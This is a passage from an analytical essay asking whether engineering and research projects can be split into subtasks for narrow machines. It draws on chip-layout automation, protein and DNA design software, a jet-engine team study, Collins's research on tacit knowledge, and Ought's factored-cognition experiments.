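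The 386 team placed its gates with TimberWolf, a program by a Berkeley graduate student. TimberWolf moved gates at random and kept the changes that improved the layout. It also kept some changes that made the layout worse, but fewer as the run went on, to avoid getting stuck early on a mediocre arrangement. A program written at Intel then tried the wiring repeatedly to find the narrowest channels that would hold it. If a signal was too slow, a designer could choose a stronger gate and run the routing again.

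In seven weeks the team used TimberWolf, an automatic layout program that contained no information about what a processor is for, to place and route 2,254 gates containing more than 10,000 transistors. At ten transistors a day, one designer would have needed a thousand working days, or about four years. The comparison is rough, since the seven weeks are calendar time and several people may have been running the software. Automatic layout also avoided errors that people made by hand, and the 386 was finished ahead of schedule.

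People kept doing the parts where density and speed mattered most. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) reports that designers continued to craft the 386's data path, the circuits that carry and combine the numbers. On the next processor, the 486, software again laid out only the control logic. Designers still laid out the data path by hand for the Pentium, released in 1993.

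According to *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), programs now carry out every stage of layout, while engineers write the scripts and constraints that direct them, then review the results. Floorplanning, which includes deciding where the large blocks go, still often needs much manual guidance.

Google tried to automate floorplanning with AlphaChip, a system that learns by trial and error. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that floorplanning had resisted automation for five decades and took engineers months, while their method took under six hours. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reported that the last three generations of Google's AI chips used AlphaChip's layouts, and Goldie later put the number at four. Igor Markov objected in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning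 for IC Macro Placement* that the 2021 paper withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that critics had not fully trained the system and had tested it on designs unlike modern chips. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and received none, and it cites critics' data in which many other tools outperform AlphaChip. The dispute hardly affects the question of generality, because those tools are also narrow.

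### The part that engineers kept

Directing the layout tools has been harder to automate than drawing. An engineer writes constraints, starts a program that may run for days, reads the reports and decides what to change. A poor floorplan may show up only as a wiring problem several stages later. Narrow programs do some of this work. The software company Synopsys, for example, sells an optimiser called DSO.ai that tries many settings of the layout tools. But *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such programs typically search only among settings and objectives that somebody has defined for them. Industry still relies heavily on experienced engineers.

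Developers are now giving much of the remaining work to general language models, which run the older programs as tools. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 such systems across chip design, with one from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) write in *LLMs in Digital EDA* that in layout, conventional software usually enforces the physics, while language models write scripts and interpret reports. They expect language models to increasingly decide which tool to run next as well.

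The models have needed a lot of help. PDAGENT-BENCH tested 11 of them. GPT-5.5, the best at writing layout scripts, got 45.5% right on the first attempt for one commercial tool and 42.2% for another. About 92% of the models' failed scripts had the right command with wrong or missing details. An agent without written guidance from engineers failed early in a full layout. With a library of engineers' scripts and advice, it completed three designs of roughly 15,000 to 35,000 cells that met their timing targets and broke no design rules. In OpenLayout, a system with similar guidance raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 18.9% to 84.4%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the unaided scores probably understate what a general model can now do.

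In one experiment, a general model even did well at placing large blocks in a layout, a job that specialised programs already did. PDAGENT-BENCH gave a fairly small vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, a picture of the layout and engineers' advice on placement. Across five test designs, the system matched or beat specialised placement programs at meeting timing targets.

The big vendors are moving the same way. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys plans to release Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, by the end of 2026. For checking that a design behaves correctly, Synopsys (2026) describes a move from tool-assisted work to a "goal-driven workflow", in which a long-running agent breaks down the goals and directs other agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools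 in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cautions that all the claims of speedups come from vendors or their customers, and that gains are harder to find in layout than in writing and checking circuit code. People still give the crucial approvals.

### Finding and designing the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape, researchers usually purified the protein, crystallized it and measured how the crystals scattered X-rays, which could take months or years. AlphaFold2, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and related sequences, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a blind contest that year, most of its predictions came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Its successor, AlphaFold 3,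 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but neither program can plan an experiment.

Protein design works in the other direction, starting with a job and finding a sequence whose folded shape will do it. A common job is to bind to a chosen spot on another protein. Early software scored candidates with equations from physics. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report by Zhang and Kuhlman, describes the current method. Designers start from a structural model of the target and select "hotspots", the amino acids that the binder should touch. A program called RFdiffusion generates a backbone, the bare path of the chain, that fits against them. Another program, ProteinMPNN, proposes a sequence likely to fold into that backbone. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 then makes a fresh prediction of the sequence's folded shape to check that it matches the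 intended one. Each step has a stated input and output, and a narrow program can perform nearly all of them.

BindCraft, a newer program, doesn't need hotspots. It begins with a random sequence and runs AlphaFold2 in reverse, changing the sequence little by little to improve the predicted fit. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft then redesigns the amino acids that don't touch the target and checks the result with a version of AlphaFold2 that wasn't trained on protein complexes. A 2026 study, *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, used both RFdiffusion and BindCraft to design binders for a protein that is overabundant in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers chose hotspots for RFdiffusion by hand or with another program, but specified none for BindCraft.

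These programs rely on generating many candidates. For that one target, an earlier version of the study reports 20,000 to 30,000 RFdiffusion structures and 1,000 to 2,000 BindCraft designs that passed the default filters. Success rates depend heavily on the filter. In the 2025 paper *AlphaDesign*, 39.1% of the binders with 50 amino acids passed the standard computer checks, but only 6% passed a stricter set. AlphaDesign is built around AlphaFold, which also supplies the checks, so the checks could miss design flaws caused by AlphaFold's own errors. The percentages are predictions, and only a laboratory test can show whether a binder sticks to its target.

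Proposing a new protein that fits a given target used to be expert work, and programs with no medical knowledge now do it. People still choose the disease and the target, set the filters and test the candidates that pass. This is the most impressive of the reply's three examples.

### Folding DNA into a chosen shape

*Tetrahedral DNA Nanostructures* traces DNA nanotechnology to 1982, when Nadrian Seeman proposed building three-dimensional networks from branched DNA. The most common method today is DNA origami, which uses many short "staple" strands to fold one long strand, the scaffold. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that each staple can match two distant stretches of the scaffold and pull them together. The designer has to find a path for the scaffold through the whole shape, then work out staples that will hold it there.

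In Cadnano, a widely used design program, a person does much of this with a mouse and keyboard. *The Art of Designing DNA Nanostructures with CAD Software* describes how the user adds helices to a grid and follows the paths of the strands on a flat blueprint, beside a rough three-dimensional picture. The user plans the route, though software of this type can generate the staple sequences.

Newer programs start from the finished shape, which the user can sketch in any graphical design tool, according to *Increasing Complexity in Wireframe DNA Nanostructures*. The input is a mesh, a list of the shape's corners and faces. *Computer-Aided Design of A-Trail Routed Wireframe DNA Nanostructures with Square Lattice Edges* describes a program that looks for a closed route running along every edge exactly once. By a theorem of Euler's, a connected shape has such a route if and only if an even number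 of edges meet at every corner. A tetrahedron has no such route, because three edges meet at each of its four corners. If the program doubles two opposite edges, each corner has four, and a route exists. The route should also leave each corner along an edge next to the one it arrived by, so that the scaffold doesn't cross itself there. The program then adds the staples and runs a physical simulation that relaxes the structure to reduce strain.

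The program DAEDALUS goes from mesh to design without feedback from the user. Two others, PERDIX and TALOS, need only the boundary of the shape and compute the interior themselves, according to *Dynamic DNA Assemblies in Biomedical Applications*. A theorem and a search have replaced the designer's judgment in choosing a good route.

Most designers still haven't handed the job over, though. The 2026 review *DNA Origami and Their Application in Biosensors* reports that designers still most commonly plan the scaffold and staples in design software. One likely reason is that the automatic programs restrict what people can build. For example, DAEDALUS can make edges only from plain double helices, which limits their stiffness. A person also has to decide what shape would be useful, and laboratory staff have to make it and check that it formed.

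### Did the machines take over the same job?

The reply assumes that the machine does what the person did, which is only partly true of chip layout because Intel changed the job first. In the mid-1970s, Intel built a program to simulate circuits as logic gates, and engineers translated the 8086 processor's design into it. The attempt failed because the program's standard gates didn't match the transistor arrangements that designers were using. By the time of the 386, a new manufacturing technology had made those arrangements less useful, and Intel could build much of the chip from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates of equal height that fit into rows. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that designers resisted such restrictions and that each project group wanted some cells of its own.

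Lattin had already argued for making chips more regular. The 8086 had 29,000 transistors, but people had to draw only 6,600 of them because the rest were repeats. Lattin estimated that a chip with 10 to 20 transistors for each one drawn would take 5 person-years to lay out, compared with 60 for an irregular chip.

Programs therefore took over an easier job that also produced a working chip, not the job of packing the Z80's odd-shaped transistors. This weakens the reply, since the 386 doesn't show that the old job never needed generality. But the defender of decomposition can concede that the old job may have needed it, because the company wanted a processor. If engineers can rearrange a project so that narrow machines are good enough, it doesn't matter whether the original arrangement needed people. Rearranging a project can make the product worse, however. Intel went on drawing the data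 path by hand because the automatic version would have been larger or slower.

AlphaFold changed the job even more. It predicts what a measurement would show, without growing crystals or taking measurements. That is enough for many purposes, but a laboratory still has to do the old job when the prediction is doubtful.

The work left to people also weakens the reply if the job in question is the engineer's whole job. In Lattin's figures, one layout designer drew, checked and corrected. On the 386, software arranged the gates, and people handled the problems it couldn't fix, such as a signal that arrived too late. If generality mattered anywhere in layout, it probably mattered most in this kind of work, and no narrow machine has taken over all of it.

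The turn to language models is some evidence that the leftover work needs generality, since developers turned to them even though narrow optimisers had a head start of several years. It isn't proof, because developers may be using general models for the same reason that employers hired general agents, which is that they were available. A general model can already read manuals and error reports, while a narrow tool for the same work would take years to build. The high share of near misses in PDAGENT-BENCH also suggests that the models mostly lacked detailed knowledge of particular tools, which a narrower system could also have. The argument from replacement currently can't be used for the leftover work, because the machines now taking it over have general ability.

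### From the automated subtasks to the rest

Automated subtasks are also a selected sample. Suppose a project has 100 subtasks, 70 of which a narrow machine could do. Engineers automate those 70 and fail with the other 30. None of the automated subtasks needed generality, but that would also be true if engineers had automated only 20 and failed with 80. We therefore can't infer from the successes what share of all subtasks needed generality. Each success still proves that its own subtask didn't, so the reply holds for the automated subtasks but not necessarily for the others.

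A better measure would start with a full list of a project's subtasks and count how many went to narrow machines. Chip layout comes close, since a program now carries out every stage, although people or general models direct it. By Gelsinger and colleagues' account, Intel built a new tool whenever the old way of doing a task became too painful, so it targeted the tasks that took the most labour, not purely the easiest ones. That makes the record somewhat more informative than a list of the easiest jobs would be. The share of subtasks counted this way is only a lower bound, because better tools may later automate some of the rest, and it has risen over time.

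General agents also built every tool in these cases and checked that it worked. For the 486, Intel stationed an engineer at Berkeley for two years, moved 15 job openings into its software department and had a team in Israel write much of the system. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. None of this shows that the subtasks needed generality, since a tool can lack the general ability of the people who made it. But it does limit the reply, because making the tool still requires general agents even if doing the subtask doesn't. This limit may matter little where thousands of projects reuse the same tool.

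Designing molecular nanotechnology with narrow programs could take a lot of work. The protein and DNA programs weaken any claim that designing new molecules always requires a general mind, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's narrower doubt about designing nanomachinery for protein-built factories to assemble. A binder sticks to its target and a DNA frame holds its shape, but a factory would need many parts that work together in sequence. None of these programs can take a request for a factory as input. Someone would have to split the request into subtasks and build tools for those that have none, without the thousands of measured examples that AlphaFold had.

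Drexler answers that developing a tool is itself a task that services could perform. No narrow machine developed a tool in these cases. BindCraft comes from an existing program, but people had the idea of running a structure predictor backwards to design something new.

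## What did workers add that no task description contained?

Layout programs and structure predictors took over subtasks that people could describe fully, but engineers on a large project also do a lot of work that nobody has described. The best field evidence for the objection comes from two studies of this work, one in a jet engine programme and one in laboratories trying to copy a new laser.

### Parts that almost stand alone

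Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI research, explained why there is always some of this work to do. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) starts with the benefits of working on one part at a time. For example, if a safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings, a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one by one in about 500 tries.

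Few real systems have parts as independent as those of the faulty safe. Simon's more realistic example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days, it is nearly even throughout the building.

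Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large if the cubicles share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they don't touch. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the links between its subsystems are weak but not negligible, like the heat flow through the room walls.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already worked out how such systems behave. Each room changes almost independently of the others in the short run, but over time it also responds to a summary of each other room's state, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens in the long run. Simon thought organisations were similar, because people deal mostly with colleagues in their own department.

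This helps the decomposition argument, because teams can work alone most of the time and the integrator needs only a few figures from each. But someone has to deal with the weak links eventually, and a weak link can have a large effect. A faint vibration at the wrong frequency, for example, can break a turbine blade. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, thought it "a little optimistic" to hope that the leftover connections matter less than the rest, because their effects are nonlinear and therefore hard to predict.

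### Who talked to whom about a jet engine

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examines how engineers dealt with such links on the PW4098, a large airliner engine that Pratt & Whitney developed from an earlier model. The company split the engine into eight systems and 54 components, and each component had its own design team. Six more teams had no hardware of their own and were responsible for making the engine work as a whole.

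The researchers asked experts on the engine how its components depended on one another. They recorded an interface wherever one component limited another's shape or passed force, material, energy or signals to it. They counted each direction separately, since a vane can shake a blade without the blade affecting the vane. The experts identified 569 interfaces out of a possible 2,862 among 54 components. The researchers then surveyed the teams about which other teams they had asked for technical information during detailed design. They found 423 such links between component teams and compared them with the interfaces.

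| | One team consulted the other | No direct consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts had identified an interface | 349 | 220 |
| Experts had identified no interface | 74 | 2,219 |

The engine was nearly decomposable in roughly Simon's sense. The study's counts imply that about 70% of pairs of components within the same system had an interface, but only 13% of pairs in different systems did. There were so many more pairs in different systems, however, that 338 of the 569 interfaces (59%) crossed a system boundary and so fell between groups, even though the work was divided well.

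Teams did not directly discuss 220 of the known interfaces, or 39%. In an online supplement, Sosa and colleagues report that teams discussed 81% of the interfaces within their own system and 48% of those that crossed a boundary. An interface's importance made little difference across boundaries, where teams discussed 54% of the strong interfaces and 45% of the weak ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers later told the researchers that they had mistaken many of the strong interfaces for weak ones.

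Many of these silences were probably harmless. Some teams got what they needed through a third team. The engine was a new version of an old one, so some interfaces had not changed, and the engineers may have remembered them well enough.

In two cases, teams working on different systems missed a strong interface between their components, and the mistakes were expensive. One overloaded parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign them and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered the problem until the first engines were in service, when it cost far more to fix.

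The 74 conversations with no matching interface are the most direct evidence of initiative. Of these, 25 were between teams whose systems had few links to the rest of the engine, and many concerned interfaces that the experts had not identified. Some teams used their experience of earlier engines to look for unexpected loads or pressures before the tests that would have revealed them. Other conversations had a more ordinary explanation, such as two components that both depended on a third.

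Pratt & Whitney also had a requirements document that teams were supposed to update regularly, partly to make them talk to each other. One turbine team realised that a planned fan test would send high loads through the whole engine, and arranged to meet a fan team about it. In two other cases, teams kept to the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. They missed load paths that the document did not list, and the missed paths caused problems later.

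This is close to what the objection predicts. The teams that did only what the document required got into trouble, and the team that went beyond it avoided some. But these are a few examples from one company, which the researchers chose to illustrate their findings, and they don't show how often keeping to the requirements worked well.

The study also gives reason to doubt that an integrator can make up for components without initiative. The six integration teams were in contact with almost every component team, yet they missed the two costly interfaces. The researchers found no significant evidence that component teams passed on information about interfaces through the integration teams.

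### Would a better specification have been enough?

One reply is that this kind of initiative only makes up for a poor specification. If the experts had listed every interface, nobody would have needed to discover one in an unplanned conversation. Pratt & Whitney's response to the study supports this. Its managers made new or existing teams formally responsible for the critical interfaces that people had missed, so handling them no longer depended on initiative. One team, for example, took charge of the loads that spread through the engine when a fan blade breaks off.

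According to *How to partition teams to move fast?*, an online debate about managing projects, each design team on the Boeing 777 had an integration manager. This person tracked how the team's changes would affect other teams and called a meeting if there was a conflict. A task description can therefore include some initiative, although the people who did this job were general agents too.

It is harder to say whether anyone could have written the better specification beforehand. One side of the same debate says that managers should divide work where few dependencies cross the boundary. The other side replies that managers often can't tell where those places are until the work has begun. In its invented example, a manager tells a team that it only has to make sure its widgets fit another team's rocks. The team plans to test the widgets with a giant resonator that would shake the whole office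 building, and no agreed interface forbids this. A commenter adds that the problem determines where the good boundaries are, and that finding them takes work.

Companies can improve their rules as they go. The economists Ellison and Holden model an organisation that does this, and find that how well its rules develop depends on the order in which situations arise. Two similar organisations can therefore end up with lasting differences in performance. On this account, good specifications come partly from past surprises. Pratt & Whitney could write better ones for its next engine because engineers on this one had found the missing interfaces or run into problems they caused.

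Testing can also find a missing interface, and it doesn't depend on anyone being curious about another team's work. A test revealed one of the two costly mistakes before the engine entered service, but after the company had built the hardware. A conversation would have revealed it earlier, which is a good reason to want workers with initiative but doesn't make them indispensable. Despite its setbacks, the programme set new industry standards for speed and cost.

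### Working to rule

Workers sometimes show how much an employer relies on unwritten effort by withdrawing it. In a work-to-rule protest, they follow the rules exactly and do nothing more, which can slow an organisation down without anyone disobeying an order. A chapter in the 2004 book *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Economics and literature* (2005), explains that no organisation can specify in advance everything it will need from its employees. Simon (1991) considered the same gap from the employer's side. If employees merely agree to take orders in return for pay, it is puzzling that they often work harder than they have to and even show initiative.

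Work-to-rule is weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. The chapter's example is Josef Švejk, the soldier in Jaroslav Hašek's satirical novel, who skilfully applies rules where they fit worst. A fictional example can't show how much a real organisation loses when its workers only follow the rules. We would need a workplace that measured its output before and during a protest, and even then the loss would depend on how complete its rules had been.

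Švejk is also a misleading model for a bounded component. Finding the place where a rule will do the most damage takes intelligence and initiative, and Švejk uses both against the army. A component with no such aim would apply a rule in the wrong place only by accident. Such a component would be more like the calutron operators at Oak Ridge, who by Nichols's account kept production going because they stuck to their instructions.

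Employers also write rules for people they expect to fill in the gaps. A slowdown therefore shows that the existing rules are incomplete, but an employer who knew that workers would do only what the rules required might write much fuller ones. How much fuller depends on how much of the missing knowledge people can put into words.

### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins studied people who tried to build a laser from written instructions alone. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Earlier designs had failed at such pressures because the current tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The new laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

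For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the TEA laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so by visiting or telephoning one that already had, or by taking in someone who had worked there. Collins added in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody succeeded by learning from a middleman who had not built the laser.

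In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one reason why lasers built from a circuit diagram failed. The diagram shows a wire joining a large capacitor to the upper electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Its inductance, the property that resists sudden changes in current, was then too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

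Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. For one version of the laser, the laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be very precise. One laboratory found them impossible to make. Another British laboratory had roughly filed its electrodes to shape, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to others could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A laser specification would not mention banister rail, so using it depended on knowledge from outside physics and a willingness to try it.

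The comparison between writing and personal contact was not entirely fair, because some scientists withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to show that you had done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. More honest articles might have worked better, but the experts could not have explained everything, because they didn't fully understand their own machines. One had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

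A later article did try to include everything, with scale drawings and even part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it and began by phoning the people who wrote it to check that the measurements were correct. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

### Unwritten or unwritable?

Workers added what Collins calls tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) defines it as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or simply did not, put into words, formulas or diagrams. This includes knowledge that would have been easy to write down, such as that a wire should be short. A component could follow that instruction without any general intelligence. If most tacit knowledge is like this, it went unwritten only because nobody needed to write it.

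Much of Collins's own classification supports this reply. It includes tricks that scientists keep secret or that journals have no room to print, details that an expert doesn't think to mention and a newcomer doesn't think to ask about, and things that are easier to point at than to describe. It also includes important things that experts do without realising it, which they may be able to explain once they understand the science better. Collins leaves open whether some abilities, such as speaking one's native language correctly, could ever be fully explained, but he doesn't think this matters much for the experiments he describes.

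A manufacturer can also build the knowledge into a machine. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, and a British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own, so it no longer needed to know about the wire.

Habits that experts don't know they have are harder to deal with. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that a sapphire crystal could keep ringing for a very long time, and nobody in the West could repeat the measurement. The experimenters hung the crystal in a loop of thread or wire, which had to absorb almost none of its vibration. In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, then had a Moscow physicist work in its laboratory for a week, and still failed. It succeeded in June 1999, when he came back for another week. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

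One of the tricks was to grease the thread, which one member of the Moscow group sometimes did by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. According to an editorial in Nature, the Western researchers struggled for years with different lubricants before they realised where the Russians' grease came from.

That instruction now fits in a sentence, as it should if the reply is right. The Western laboratories had needed it badly, but nobody had known it was worth writing down. A video of the Moscow laboratory would have helped, but it would also have shown many details that made no difference. A component working from the video would have had to copy every detail or work out which ones mattered.

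### What one subtask teaches about the others

Steve Newman, a programmer who helped create what became Google Docs, thinks workers also add what they learn by staying on a project. His *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* points out that finishing a subtask leaves a programmer with a slightly better understanding of the problem as well as a piece of code. The programmer may also have found a handy way to test similar code or learned something about the data. One such lesson may not change anything, but twenty may lead the programmer to rethink the whole approach. This learning can't build up if a separate AI agent does each subtask and then loses its memory.

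Newman contrasts two projects. In 2005 he and two friends spent about four months, or roughly one person-year of work, building the first version of Writely, which Google later bought and turned into Google Docs. The work was difficult because several people had to be able to edit a document at once and web browsers were full of bugs. But all three could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up without worrying much about the long term.

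The other project, Scalyr, took about 100 person-years. Over ten years, a team that grew to dozens of engineers built a system that ran on thousands of servers and searched huge quantities of computer logs. Faults appeared too quickly to fix one at a time, so the engineers had to find single changes that would prevent a whole class of them. When Scalyr lost its largest customer, they spent months deciding what to do. They concluded that their real advantage was fast, cheap processing, which had been a minor detail of the original idea, and spent several years rebuilding around it. Newman doubts that he could have done any of this in 2005.

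Newman infers that an AI able to handle a one-person-year project may still struggle with a much larger one. His inference rests mainly on his own experience, and the two projects differed in more than size. Scalyr had paying customers and ten years of accumulated code, so some of its problems came from running a business for a long time. A reader who does research on language models objected that projects in that field usually take three or four months, and that even the larger ones are easy to split into parts. If so, Newman's argument matters less there than for a product like Scalyr.

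One reply is that components can write down what they learn. Losing all memory after each subtask is a design choice. People on large projects don't rely on memory alone either, but leave comments in code, keep lists of faults and write up what went wrong. A specification could require every component to report anything unexpected along with its result.

One of Newman's own examples partly supports this. A senior engineer at Scalyr would look through a report of the past month's faults and see a pattern that pointed to a single fix. The lessons of many separate incidents had therefore reached the engineer in writing. But the engineer still had to work out what the incidents meant together, and Newman says that seeing such patterns took years of experience, much of it with Scalyr's own system.

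Records therefore reduce what each component has to remember, but someone still has to interpret them. The integrator could do this, and then most components would need less generality while the integrator would need more. It would also have a lot to read, because the components can't predict which of their hints will matter.

### Old problems and new ones

The replies are strongest for work that somebody has done before. When engineers already know about a hidden load, a manager can assign a team to deal with it, and physicists who know why a laser fails can add a line to the instructions. A defender of decomposition can reasonably expect bounded components with good records to do much of this work, even if the people who first did it needed initiative.

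On a new project, someone or something has to make the discovery first. In these studies it was usually a person, often one doing something slightly different from the assigned task. That doesn't mean every worker has to be able to do this. The 25 unplanned conversations between the engine's more self-contained systems made up only 6% of all links between component teams. A project might manage with a few general agents who look for such problems, plus a great deal of testing, though it would then have the extra work of sending every surprise to them.

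Pratt & Whitney's engineers knew from earlier engines where to look for missing interfaces. The builders of a first nanofactory would have no earlier model, so they should expect their list to omit a larger share of the interfaces. It is hard to judge from field studies how badly the builders would do without initiative, because nobody stopped the engineers or the physicists from using theirs. Experiments that deliberately restrict workers are better suited to that question.

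## What happens when people are confined to small pieces of a problem?

Between September and November 2018, the non-profit research group Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles ten minutes at a time. The first player received a puzzle, a shared document for notes and a window for writing code. After ten minutes that player had to stop, and someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which a website could check automatically.

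The volunteers kept nearly everything that made them general agents. They could reason and program, and they were free to do whatever they thought would help. But Ought limited their time, so they had no chance to get to know the problem.

Relay was an early test of "factored cognition". Ought (2018) describes this as answering difficult questions by breaking the thinking into small pieces, which people or machines can work on without knowing the big picture.

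### Ten minutes on a puzzle

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The organisers expected one of their players, working alone, to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them altogether, and solved four.

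That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, so people working alone would probably have solved far more than four in the same time. But the players spread their time unevenly. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so those problems got at most 50 minutes each. There was also no control group, and the players had no practice at handing over work. The organisers concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of solving such problems.

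In the longest chain, forty-one players worked on one problem for nearly seven hours and made substantial progress, but they never fixed a mistake in a single line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a fairly large program, and ten minutes was too short for that. In another chain, the players got an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. So the players could do subtasks but had trouble creating them, because whoever splits up a problem has to understand it first. In effect, Relay had no integrator, though some players tried to do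 that job by marking which notes others could skip, or by using their turns to tidy the document and write out next steps.

More notes might not have helped. In a separate experiment on tool use, researchers limited what each person could pass on to the next. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because people with a theory stopped experimenting too soon.

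### Judging an argument one step at a time

Participants in Ought's other tests saw only their own piece of the problem, whereas relay players could see all of it if they read fast enough. Ought built software called Mosaic that arranges a question as a tree, with smaller questions branching off larger ones. In late 2018, it held seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test (Ought, 2018). Ought described these sessions as exploratory and did not offer them as evidence for or against factored cognition.

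In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought reports that it stopped asking participants to produce answers in pieces and asked them to check answers in pieces instead, because splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees. Among its other reasons was that checking is often easier than solving, as with a sudoku.

In the new version, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who could read the whole review gave different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts disagreed about those too, so each question went to a new judge, who chose between two answers in the same way. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one tree of questions for over two months and completed 195 assignments without settling the original question. Ought had not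 yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Even a reliable version would give the decomposition argument only limited support, because the experts read the whole review and the judges only checked the experts' answers. An engineering project would still need a person or system to produce the design.

In the next, smaller test, Ought (2020) had experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and write claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. For each claim, one expert built a case from short quotations, sometimes with intermediate subclaims, and another added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges' combined estimate was high enough at every step.

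| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only fragments could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones. But rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, and Ought chose the rules for combining the estimates after seeing the results. Other rules lowered accuracy on the longest arguments to 59% or 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

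If an argument is rejected whenever any step fails, longer arguments are more likely to be rejected even when they are sound. The longest ones in this test had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true claims were accepted. If the judges' errors were independent, they accepted a sound step about 81% of the time, since 0.81 to the power of 4.2 is roughly 0.42. The same judges would accept a sound argument of 20 steps less than 2% of the time. To accept 90% of such arguments, they would have to accept each sound step 99.5% of the time. A project that divides its work more finely therefore needs more reliable workers or some way to catch their mistakes. Ought gave each step to at least four people for this reason.

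Some of the errors show what the judges were missing. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made it look likely. Anyone who read the whole review would have known that these were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. In Ought's notation, with *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotation and *t* for the full text, the problem looks like this:

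P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The quotation alone makes the claim more likely than not, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. Conversely, one review's description of a decent woman's bad encounters made clear that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

The judges were intelligent enough to understand these reviews, and would probably have assessed the activists correctly if they had read the whole page. Their mistakes are evidence that context matters, but they are very weak evidence about whether the job needs general intelligence, because every judge had it.

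### An encyclopedia article for three dollars

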